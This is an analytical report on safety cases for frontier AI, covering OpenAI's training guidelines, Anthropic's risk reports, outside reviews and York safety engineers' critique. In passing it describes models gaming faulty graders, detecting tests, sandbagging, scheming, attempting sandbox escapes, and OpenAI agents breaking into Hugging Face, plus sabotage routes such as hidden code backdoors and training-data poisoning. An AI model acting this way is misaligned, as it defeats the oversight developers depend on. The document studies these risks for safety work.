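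The first part covers what training teaches the model. If a coding exercise has a faulty grader, a model may learn to earn the reward by changing the test instead of fixing the program. OpenAI recommends using AI agents and human reviewers to find such exercises, and penalising models that exploit them. It also recommends that developers track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set limits beyond which training must stop. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because training could then teach the model to write reasoning that earns a high score, and people who monitor that reasoning would learn less from it.

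To test containment, OpenAI recommends using checkpoints from frontier training runs to attack its own sandboxes (isolated computing environments), after a safety analysis. The attacks should also cover every service the model could reach, such as a stored copy of web pages. Records of agents' actions should go into storage that nobody can later alter, so that neither a model nor a careless employee can erase them.

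The monitors should miss few cases of misbehaviour, even if this produces more false alarms. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, explains that OpenAI sets a deadline for each priority alert, and the training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges the alert in time. This partly answers a defeater in AISI's cyber template, that developers have strong incentives not to shut a system down, because the run stops unless someone responds. But a tired engineer could still acknowledge an alert and let the run continue, so the rule also depends on what people must do after they respond.

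The review has several steps:

1. The training team writes its safety argument.
2. Another team member writes a dissent, which looks for gaps and gives an independent estimate of the risk.
3. The training team responds to the dissent.
4. Senior leaders review the argument. They include a research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

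Three vetoes provide less protection than they seem to if all three leaders rely on the same document. Suppose each leader has a 50 per cent chance of noticing a fatal flaw. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one will notice it is about 88 per cent. If they all trust the written dissent to have found any flaws, the chance may be much closer to 50 per cent. The written dissent is still better than an informal meeting, because later reviewers can see which objections someone raised and how the team answered them.

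OpenAI also wants the senior leader in charge of a run to answer for the safety argument and for the response to any incident. According to Bu, it includes this responsibility in performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can read the argument, and auditors should get enough access to check it. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company should immediately start its plan for pausing every affected run.

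After a serious incident, researchers should repeat parts of the training with selected changes to find the cause. OpenAI would tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its conclusions at the end. Bu reported that the company was still implementing these recommendations and expected to revise them.

### Would this amount to a safety case?

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that full implementation would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of existing practice, but he did not think it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries was OpenAI's reliance on listing the remaining risks, a weakness also found in AISI's template.

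He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. If a sandbox blocks 99 of 100 escape attempts, counting only successful escapes would record one incident instead of 100. That many attempts would be strong evidence against any claim that training made the model trustworthy. He would also have given vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that one level of management did not hold them all.

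Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that OpenAI started by assuming its training must happen and then promised to minimise incidents. In his view, it should first guarantee that its models will not interfere with other people's systems, and train only if it can keep that guarantee. Safety engineers would recognise this as a dispute about the top-level claim, because a training run may still be unacceptably dangerous after the developer has reduced incidents as far as it can.

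Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that safety testers found GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. She writes that the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway, before the September guidelines. Her example shows why the burden of proof matters, because under the usual presumption that a system is unsafe, the testers' answer would have been a reason to wait.

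### The first months of the new process

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, three days after it published the guidelines. Singh reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that, before resuming, the company had added safeguards and barred internet access during frontier training. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Under the September guidelines, OpenAI would have to ask whether such a discovery undermined its argument for each run in progress.

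On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the "new processes" the company had introduced. Seven weeks earlier, OpenAI had called them an aspiration. The post also extends formal checks beyond training. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI relies most on sandboxes and monitoring at first, when it knows least about the model's alignment. As the model gains access to more systems, alignment and controls on the wider system become more important.

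A safety review does not have to include a full safety case. OpenAI writes that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions and that a board committee may oversee them, but it does not require either to do so.

Outside reviewers have also begun work. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose assessments it described as "complementing our safety cases". Apollo, which was one of AISI's original partners on safety case sketches, is sending six people for four months. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will assess:

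- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims could form part of a trustworthiness argument, with the last one as a safeguard in case the others are wrong. They also depend on each other. If monitors cannot detect the reasoning behind subversion, a clean record of internal use is much less reassuring, because any attempts may have gone unnoticed.

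Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

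### Promises that depend on competitors

All three companies make some of their precautions depend on what their rivals do. Under its policy on pausing, Anthropic considers its lead over rivals. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards, according to Rodriguez. When Google DeepMind decides whether a release is acceptable, it may consider whether equally capable models with few safeguards are already public, since its own model would add little risk if they were.

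Google DeepMind's reasoning can be correct for a single release. If criminals can already download a model that does what they want, another such model may not help them much. But if one company releases a poorly protected model, a second company can use it to justify weaker safeguards, which gives the first less reason to improve its own. Both companies could write accurate safety cases about the risk they each add while the total risk stays far too high.

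A common minimum standard would make it harder for a company to excuse lowering its own standard by pointing to a competitor. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. If its members agreed to require safety cases and accept outside review of them, a company could no longer use another member's lower standard as an excuse, though it could still point to developers that had not joined.

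## Have developers written safety cases?

No developer appears to have published a full safety case for a frontier model. Anthropic has come closest, with a series of reports since October 2025 that argue from numbered claims to a conclusion about risk. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases, but it appears not to have published them. Google DeepMind also appears not to have published any it may have written under its framework. Companies may therefore be doing more than their published documents show, but outsiders can't check the unpublished work.

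### A yardstick from 2024

In October 2024, Buhl and colleagues made recommendations to developers that can serve as a yardstick. Four of them concern the safety case itself:

- Write one for the next generation of frontier systems.
- Do not deploy later generations until a safety case has passed internal review.
- Sketch it when planning the training run, then keep updating it after deployment, both periodically and after events such as a new jailbreak.
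- Share it with outsiders, especially governments.

They said the first safety cases could "simply make explicit the arguments that are implicit" in model cards and safety frameworks. They told developers not to wait for an agreed method, because writing early cases was probably essential to finding one. They also warned decision-makers not to rely on these early cases.

A reader checking whether a published document is a safety case can look for a top-level claim, an explicit argument, stated defeaters and outside review. Buhl and colleagues distinguish a safety case from a collection of relevant facts and from a checklist of good practice, so a document can contain a great deal of safety information without being a safety case.

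### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on the technical safety of artificial general intelligence uses AISI's definition of a safety case. It builds on that definition with two kinds of argument, one that a model lacks the ability to cause harm and one that its safeguards are good enough. These are patterns for future arguments, so they include explicit reasoning but no top-level claim about a particular product.

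Mary Phuong and colleagues at the company came closer to a safety case for real models in May 2025. They built tests of stealth and situational awareness, and argued that a model that fails them is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming. None of the frontier models they tested showed a worrying level of either ability. The work includes a claim, an argument and evidence, but it covers only the danger of scheming.

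The company promises to have a safety case approved before the general release of any model at a critical capability level, which matches the second recommendation. Outsiders cannot tell how well it keeps this promise, because it appears not to have published a safety case that went through the procedure.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic (2025) began with a trial run, the *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which it finalised in October 2025. The report assessed the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4, released in May. Anthropic's policy required such reports only for more capable models, so no decision depended on this one. An internal team and METR reviewed the report, and Anthropic published their reviews. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

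Anthropic called the document a "risk report" to emphasise that it was not claiming to have achieved "a specific pre-determined level of risk". A safety case, by contrast, has to show that the risk is acceptable, so someone must decide how much risk is acceptable, preferably before seeing the results.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February was the first under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic rated four risks:

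| Source of catastrophic risk | Anthropic's rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic's report covers the whole company, including models that only its staff use, so it can cover a dangerous internal model that a review tied to public releases would miss. Anthropic planned to publish a new report every three to six months, but a report on a fixed timetable does not have to come before any particular release. Anthropic concluded that its development and deployment "to date" passed a cost-benefit test. That conclusion was about decisions it had already made, whereas Buhl and colleagues wanted the argument to come before the decision.

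In April, Anthropic also published an *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for one model, Claude Mythos Preview, and corrected it three days later. One correction clarified that red-teamers had attacked only a key component of the monitoring system. In a safety case, that evidence would support a claim about the component, but the developer would need a further argument that the rest of the system works.

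### The argument about sabotage

In the February report, sabotage means that an AI model uses its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with the organisation's work or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model might alter the results of safety research. The table below sets out Anthropic's main argument about Claude Opus 4.6 as claims and evidence. Anthropic discusses some of the doubts listed in the last column, including sandbagging and the model's awareness of being tested. The other doubts are inferences.

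| Claim | Main evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous goals were unlikely from the start | Experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty of producing subtly misaligned models for research | The new model may differ from earlier ones in an important way |
| The model has no consistent dangerous goals | Tests of its alignment before release | Training may have taught it to do well on the tests |
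| It could not undermine those tests | Its unreliability on complex tasks, tests of its ability to sabotage, and studies of its internal workings | It may recognise when it is being tested |
| It can do little planning in secret or long work alone | Weak reasoning when it does not write its steps down, and limits on long software tasks | It may be sandbagging |
| Safeguards would limit the damage | Monitoring, security controls, and obstacles to passing on complex plans | Monitoring may not cover every setting |

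Anthropic then considers eight routes to harm, including hiding backdoors in code, poisoning the training data of future models, and sabotaging decisions in a major government.

The argument combines three types of argument that Clymer and colleagues had distinguished. The claims about the model's goals support trustworthiness, the claims about what it cannot do support inability, and the claim about safeguards supports control. This gives some protection if one type fails, but the claims also depend on each other, since alignment tests provide little evidence if the model can deceive the testers.

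Suppose experience with earlier models suggests a 5 per cent chance that a new model has dangerous goals. If the tests would catch 90 per cent of such models and never fail a harmless one, a pass reduces the chance to about 0.5 per cent. If a dangerous model could always deceive the testers, the chance would stay at 5 per cent after a pass. If there is a one in five chance that a dangerous model has this ability, the risk after a pass is about 1.5 per cent, nearly three times the original 0.5 per cent.

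These numbers are invented, but a full safety case would have to address the dependence they illustrate. It would explain how confident readers must be in each claim to accept the conclusion, and either answer each doubt or accept the remaining risk. It would also list the changes to the model or its use that would make the argument out of date.

### A clearer argument in August

Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is more explicit. Its section "Claims and core argument" introduces eight claims about misalignment, some with several subclaims. Anthropic distinguishes misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and reversible harm from irreversible harm.

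Anthropic also words its claims according to their strength. It considers catastrophic harm from misalignment it already knows about "likely to be mitigated", but harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Another claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is a completeness claim like those in AISI's cyber template.

Anthropic lists four limitations that could serve as defeaters. Models might be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes, or might detect more often that they are being tested. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, and some forms of context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

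The August report therefore has a top-level conclusion, an explicit argument and stated defeaters, and METR later reviewed it. But its conclusion is a rating, which does not establish whether the risk is acceptable. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The company did not plan to release Model 2, an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, but it was not slowing development broadly. If Anthropic had set a limit in advance, readers could have checked whether the increase should have stopped any of its work.

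### The missing filters

In August, Anthropic also disclosed a failure that its February report had missed. Anthropic uses automatic filters called classifiers to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons, and in February it had counted them among its protections. But from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

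About 50,000 contractors used these platforms, according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. A setting meant only for Anthropic's staff had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so ordinary monitoring could not reveal the problem. Anthropic later searched the conversations with Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams. The company found no clearly malicious use.

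The February conclusion that the risk was very low may still have been correct, but the argument for it was unsound. According to the iXBT article, Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk.

A full safety case would have included a side-claim that the classifiers run wherever people outside the company can use the model. Writing this down would not have guaranteed that anyone checked it, but a reviewer would have known to ask for a list of those places. Anthropic acknowledged that the discovery made it more likely that other unknown problems exist. The discovery should also reduce confidence in other arguments that assume Anthropic's safeguards run as designed.

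### How much the reviewers could check

METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments several times, with varying access. For the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR (2026) an unredacted copy and other materials. Anthropic also shared private material for METR's review of the February report's section on automated research. METR (2026) wrote in that review, published in May, that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had devoted about five pages to this risk, compared with 45 on sabotage.

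METR criticised the argument, so the conclusion could still be true, but the developer has the burden of proof in a safety case. The criticism came about three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, too late to affect the release.

METR had much less material for its review of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Buhl and colleagues recommend that reviewers verify selected evidence, for instance by repeating a test, which is impossible with the report alone. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms in future because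 Anthropic had since announced new arrangements for independent evaluators.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could also have requested an outside review of the August report. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so as of that month.

Anthropic also gave Claude Mythos 5, one of the models the report covers, access to internal documents and asked it to review the report. According to iXBT, Mythos 5 found the report mostly candid but said that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified and that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair and published it. The model's praise is weak evidence, since a misaligned model would have reason to approve a reassuring report about itself. Its criticisms are more useful because people can check them against the documents.

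### OpenAI

OpenAI has described its procedures for reviewing safety arguments in more detail than the arguments themselves. Its Safety Advisory Group provides a form of internal review, but under the *Preparedness Framework* the company's leaders can reject the group's recommendations.

In 2025 OpenAI also introduced Safeguards Reports, in which it explains how it designed its safeguards and checked that they work. These reports could supply much of the evidence for a safety case. OpenAI's system cards, the public documents that accompany its models, contain further evidence. Buhl and colleagues thought in 2024 that system cards arguably already contained inability arguments.

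GPT-6 Astra was too capable for that approach, so OpenAI relied on its safeguards. Irregular, an outside assessor, evaluated the model's abilities but not the whole argument. To turn this material into a safety case, OpenAI would need to show that its other protections catch enough of the harmful requests Astra does not refuse.

OpenAI's November 2026 post also contains material for an argument about containment during training. OpenAI runs models in restricted environments on virtual machines and cuts the computing cluster off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models try to escape, or to contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. In a safety case, the claim would be that a model in training cannot reach the live internet, and the failed attempts would be evidence.

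One possible defeater, or reason the argument could fail, is that the attacking models deliberately underperformed. Another is that a later checkpoint could escape even though today's strongest models cannot. OpenAI writes that it monitors frontier models in "most" deployment settings, including all internal settings where the models use tools. A safety case would list the unmonitored settings and explain why they are safe. Anthropic's experience with its contractors shows why listing them matters.

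OpenAI expects that safety cases for AI will be difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. In September it was working on a framework to turn its guidelines into formal practice.

### Signs of AISI's influence

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper is the clearest evidence that AISI's work reached a developer, because it uses AISI's definition of a safety case. This is a modest form of influence, though, and AISI had taken the definition from the Ministry of Defence. The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, also discuss safety cases. They show that the idea spread among researchers and governments, but not that companies acted on it.

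Anthropic's reports resemble AISI's sketches in dividing a conclusion into narrower claims and stating the doubts, but there is no visible link between them. Anthropic was planning "affirmative cases" before AISI announced its programme, and it presented its 2025 pilot as practice for its own policy. Both organisations may have drawn on the same earlier research. AISI may still have influenced Anthropic through private discussions, which would leave little public trace.

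AISI's influence on OpenAI is similarly uncertain. OpenAI adopted the term "safety case" two years after AISI's founding post, but it refers to safety-critical industries as the model for its approach. The attack on Hugging Face two months earlier is a more obvious reason for OpenAI's new requirements than anything AISI published.

No company appears to have published a completed version of AISI's cyber template, even though AISI asked organisations to start applying such templates to real systems.

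### Can companies make the argument in time?

In early 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated a less than 20 per cent chance that frontier companies would succeed in making "high-assurance" safety cases. The estimate applies if, within four years, they build and use AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. By high assurance he meant a thorough, auditable argument that the company's activities carry very little existential risk, perhaps less than 0.25 per cent over its lifetime.

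One obstacle is security. Greenblatt thought that a company would very likely have to protect its models against the most determined attacks by the most capable states, and that no company was likely to manage this within four years.

Another is scheming. He thought there was about a 15 per cent chance that all the evidence about a model would look favourable, and even then he might still see a 3 per cent chance that it was scheming. Getting from 3 per cent to 0.25 per cent would take a further twelvefold reduction in risk. AI control could provide some of that reduction, but he saw perhaps a 40 per cent chance that the company could not achieve even a tenfold reduction and remain competitive.

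Clymer's proposal that each trusted system could vouch for its successor is more hopeful. Greenblatt considered the related possibility that earlier AI systems could speed up safety research, and estimated that, on optimistic assumptions, they might add the equivalent of six years of work. Most of that would come from systems already powerful enough to need high-assurance safety cases themselves. He thought a safety case for 5 per cent risk would be more achievable but would probably still require the same level of security.

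Greenblatt also doubted that companies would stop if they could not make the argument, because a pause might have to last many years. In many circumstances he would not want a more responsible company to pause, since it could use its models to reduce the risks created by others. He therefore preferred research that could produce clear evidence of danger over tests whose bad results would change nobody's behaviour.

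Events since then partly support Greenblatt. Anthropic has dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. OpenAI did pause training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, so safety concerns can delay a company. But it resumed frontier training within weeks, a much smaller sacrifice than Greenblatt had in mind.

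## Do safety engineers accept the institute's sketches as safety cases?

Safety researchers at the University of York support the idea of safety cases for frontier AI, but they don't think the work by AISI and others follows engineering practice for safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins and colleagues argue that AI alignment researchers borrowed the name and the notation but left out much of the work that engineers do before a system is finished. Engineers use a safety case from the first design onwards to find and reduce hazards, whereas AISI's cyber template is an argument about a finished model.

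The critique by Feakins and colleagues appeared in conference proceedings on 15 July 2026. AISI appears not to have replied to it directly, but that may mean little, since AISI appears to have published nothing under the label of safety cases in the year before. Its earlier publications concede some of the critique's points. The critique comes from York, which is only one group in a large profession, and the steps in the cyber template come from work by another safety engineer, Robin Bloomfield.

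### Safe by testing or safe by design

Feakins and colleagues argue that an aeroplane is safe to fly because its engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not because it didn't crash when tested. Checking what happens when a bird hits a propeller is one step in a long safety argument. They think much of the work on frontier AI instead treats a model as safe because its developer could not find anything wrong with it at release.

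The difference affects how a developer handles a hazard. Suppose a model could give useful advice on making a chemical weapon. A developer who looks for this only at release can add a filter and test again. Safety engineers would first try to remove the hazard, for instance by leaving the relevant documents out of the training data. Doing this at release would mean training the model again. Feakins and colleagues accept that filtering the training data can't remove this hazard completely, because there is so much of it. Safety engineers would then reduce what was left with training, filters and checks on users. Finally, a "risk owner" would decide whether to accept the remaining risk or pay for more protection.

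This criticism fits the cyber template well, since Goemans and colleagues covered only the decision to deploy, but it fits AISI's later work less well. The debate sketch by Buhl and colleagues relies on training that continues while the company uses the model, and in the misuse example the red team keeps working after release. On AISI's blog, Buhl and colleagues also describe a safety case that evolves during development.

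Feakins and colleagues acknowledge some of this but find it too brief. They have a point, because none of the sketches appears to show a developer keeping a list of hazards from the start and using it to change the model. Their criticism is also supported by an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, since a safety case written for a release would have come too late to prevent it.

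The narrow focus may already have misled other researchers. Military engineers keep reassessing a system until they take it out of service, but Feakins and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Bowen and three co-authors took the Ministry of Defence's rules to mean that testing can stop once a developer has one compelling safety case.

Feakins and colleagues also object to writing a separate case for each stage, such as the "pretraining safety case" that Hilton and colleagues mention, because decisions at one stage affect the others. But a company has to decide whether to start training before it knows what the model will be like, so it needs some safety argument before training. A single safety case with a new version for each decision would provide that argument and still cover how the stages affect each other.

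### The missing argument about the organisation

Feakins and colleagues at York read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments about a company's organisation and training culture matter only for low-capability systems. The York researchers think the opposite may be true, because the safety of a powerful model that nobody fully understands depends more on the people around it.

The AI Security Institute had conceded much of this point in 2024, when it listed safety culture and staff training among the gaps in its template. But it has not published a sketch of an argument about either, so the criticism still applies.

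No test of the model or of Anthropic's filters would have revealed that contractors were working without the filters. Finding that out required knowing who was using which platform and who was responsible for checking it.

### The York case study

Feakins and colleagues drew their own safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation about two hazardous events. One is output that helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue different aims later. Researchers define deceptive alignment in different ways, so the diagram requires the author to choose between two published definitions.

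The argument divides the problem differently from AISI's template:

| Level of the argument | Cyber template | York case study |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level claim | Deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk | The system does not lead to catastrophic impact in a stated setting |
| First division | Conventional and novel attacks | The two hazardous events |
| Next division | Attacker, method and target | Controls during development, at deployment and afterwards |
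| Typical evidence | The model's score on hacking exercises | How much a control reduced the hazard |

For weapons, the evidence covers filtered training data, training against harmful answers, resistance to jailbreaks, checks on who may use the model, and monitoring after release. For deceptive alignment, it includes studies of whether the model detects that it is being tested, and training by debate, for which Feakins and colleagues cite AISI's sketch. They therefore treat an argument that AISI developed at length as one control among several, and the two approaches are compatible.

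The case study is also a template, because its results are blanks such as "X%", and filling them in would not be enough to complete the case. Suppose filtering the training data cut dangerous answers from 1,000 per million requests to 100. Whether that 90 per cent reduction counts as "sufficiently controlled" depends on what a criminal could do with the remaining 100. To judge that, the developer would need a risk model with an attacker and a target, which the cyber template has and the York diagram lacks.

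Deceptive alignment is a further difficulty, because a model that shows fewer signs of deception after training may have become either more honest or better at hiding its deception. Goemans and colleagues listed deliberate underperformance as a defeater, but the York diagram contains no claim that rules it out.

The case study also weakens one of York's smaller complaints, that the cyber template attaches evidence directly to a claim about novel attacks. Feakins and colleagues attach results directly to their own lowest-level claims, as Goal Structuring Notation allows.

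### How well do the older methods transfer?

Feakins and colleagues recommend borrowing more from established industries, including hazard logs, which record each hazard and who must deal with it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) had already applied a method from those industries to frontier AI. In STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, analysts look for ways the controls on a system could lead to harm, such as an operator approving an action too early.

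Another suggestion is to develop an equivalent of safety integrity levels, which specify how much a protective measure must reduce a risk. Suppose an unprotected plant would have a fatal leak every ten years, and its regulator tolerates one every 10,000 years. The protection must make leaks 1,000 times rarer. Feakins and colleagues see a possible parallel in Google DeepMind's critical capability levels. But those levels describe what a model can do, and nobody can yet calculate a credible reduction factor for the model's safeguards. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods to struggle with frontier AI.

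Feakins and colleagues also recommend keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a company may stop adding protection when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. They note that even a tiny chance of human extinction seems to make the risk infinite, and think the principle eases this problem. But it can do so only after someone has put a finite value on the loss, because any reduction in the probability of an infinite loss would justify any cost, and the company could never stop adding protection.

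Safety engineering also developed mainly to prevent accidents, whereas the cyber template deals with people who look for weaknesses on purpose. Feakins and colleagues criticise another paper for proposing a "national security safety case", because safety and security have historically been separate fields. The warning is fair, but it also applies to their own proposals, since a deceptive model might evade checks deliberately, as a human attacker would.

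### The BIG argument

A larger York group had proposed a structure for a complete AI safety case a year earlier. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts with the whole system in its setting and treats the AI model as one part of it. BIG stands for "balanced" (weighing safety against values such as privacy and fairness), "integrated" (connecting the technical argument to the social one) and "grounded" (relying on established safety practice).

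The argument has four modules:

- **Ethics:** the benefits and remaining risks fall fairly on everyone affected, and no group bears only the risk.
- **System:** the product stays safe both within the conditions it was designed for and outside them.
- **Purpose-specific model:** a model trained for one job meets the safety requirements that the system places on it.
- **General-purpose model:** a model such as a chatbot's does not have capabilities that cause unacceptable outcomes, or controls reduce the risk.

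The ethics module is at the top, the system module supports it, and one or both of the model modules support the system. AISI's cyber template would fit inside the last one.

One of York's examples shows how a hazard can change a model's design. Researchers trained a model to recommend treatment for sepsis, including doses of a drug that raises blood pressure. A sudden change in dose can seriously harm a patient. The model recommended a large change in 35 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for clinicians treating the same patients. The researchers therefore gave the model information about the change in dose and added a penalty to its training:

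penalty = λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The dose is in micrograms per kilogram per minute, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero for a change of 0.5 and λ for a change of 1.75. After retraining, the model recommended a large change in 8 per cent of cases. This is a big improvement but still more than twice the clinicians' rate, so someone would have to justify the difference or keep working on it.

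Developers of frontier models rarely have a number as convenient as a change in dose. It is harder to measure how much an answer about network security will help a criminal. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that designing for safety may be among the hardest things to achieve with frontier models, given how companies develop them. They suggest applying it to the products that use those models instead.

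They also accept that some capabilities are worrying in any setting, such as hiding behaviour during tests. They call the existing work on frontier safety cases "significant and essential" but think it leaves major gaps. Ibrahim Habli co-wrote both York papers, so the later one reads better as a demand for a fuller safety case than as a rejection of AISI's work.

### What would the cyber template need?

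A developer would have to add a good deal to the cyber template to meet the BIG argument. The last column below is an inference from the two documents.

| Part of the BIG argument | What the template provides | What the developer would add |
|---|---|---|
| Fair distribution of risk and benefit | Nothing; it leaves benefits to other decision-makers | Reasons why a water company should bear a risk from a product that benefits others |
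| A defined system and setting | Attackers and targets, but no particular product | The users, the tools the model can reach and the people who supervise it |
| Hazards of the whole system | Deliberate attacks | Accidents, such as a coding assistant that introduces a security flaw |
| Safety requirements traced to design and data | Claims traced down to test scores | Decisions in training that each hazard led to |
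| Confidence that the list of hazards is complete | Side-claims, some without evidence | A separate argument about how the developer found and reviewed the hazards |
| Updates during use | Monitoring and a protocol for revision | A link from each incident back to the claim it affects |

Some of these additions would matter little if the inability argument held. A model that can't help an attacker in any setting can't help one through a particular website, so Goemans and colleagues had a good reason to leave the website out for that danger. Once a model is capable enough to help, the risk depends on its safeguards, its users and the company that monitors them. The York criticism therefore grew stronger as the models of 2026 became too capable for the template's inability argument.

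AISI's scope is narrower partly by choice. It concentrates on serious security risks, whereas Habli and colleagues also want safety cases to cover harm to a single patient or road user. A research body can reasonably limit its work this way, but a developer who releases a product is responsible for both kinds of harm.

The BIG argument has its own gaps. Habli and colleagues admit that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into requirements, and they call for case studies of real systems. A general-purpose model is also used in far more settings than a sepsis model. Its developer could not write a complete system argument for all of them, so much of the work would fall to the businesses that use the model, and they often lack the information they need.

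### Arguing for safety or looking for danger

Ryan Greenblatt worries that writing a safety case, even a complete one, leads researchers to argue that a model is safe. He would rather have companies publish risk reports. He thinks collecting evidence would be more useful because people disagree so much about the risks.

Suppose a model passes 19 of 20 honesty tests. Someone writing a safety case has 19 pieces of evidence and one awkward result to explain, but in a risk report the failure is the most important finding.

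Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt's criticism echoes their own. They argue that, in established practice, building a safety case should involve gathering evidence about risk throughout development. This only partly answers his criticism, because they describe the aim of a risk assessment as "to build an argument internally and externally that your system will be safe". Someone who gathers evidence for that purpose from the first day has the same reason to prefer good news, but over a longer period.

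Habli and colleagues report that the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan highlighted how safety cases can turn into paperwork that does little for safety. One accident can't show how often this happens in older industries or whether a risk report would have helped.

Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024 that decision-makers should review a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Neither fact shows that risk cases and safety cases would work badly together. A second document written by people who want to find danger would directly address Greenblatt's worry, though it would cost more.

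AISI addresses this with a red team, which can reject a safety case before it reaches the decision-maker. The red team can catch a bad argument, but a reviewer who starts from a finished document mostly sees the questions its writer thought to ask. Anthropic's February report did not cover the contractors' platforms, so even a careful reader might not have asked about them. A critic who examined the system independently while the writer was still working would be more likely to notice such omissions. The written dissent in OpenAI's guidelines is only a partial substitute, because its author belongs to the training team and starts after the team has written its argument.
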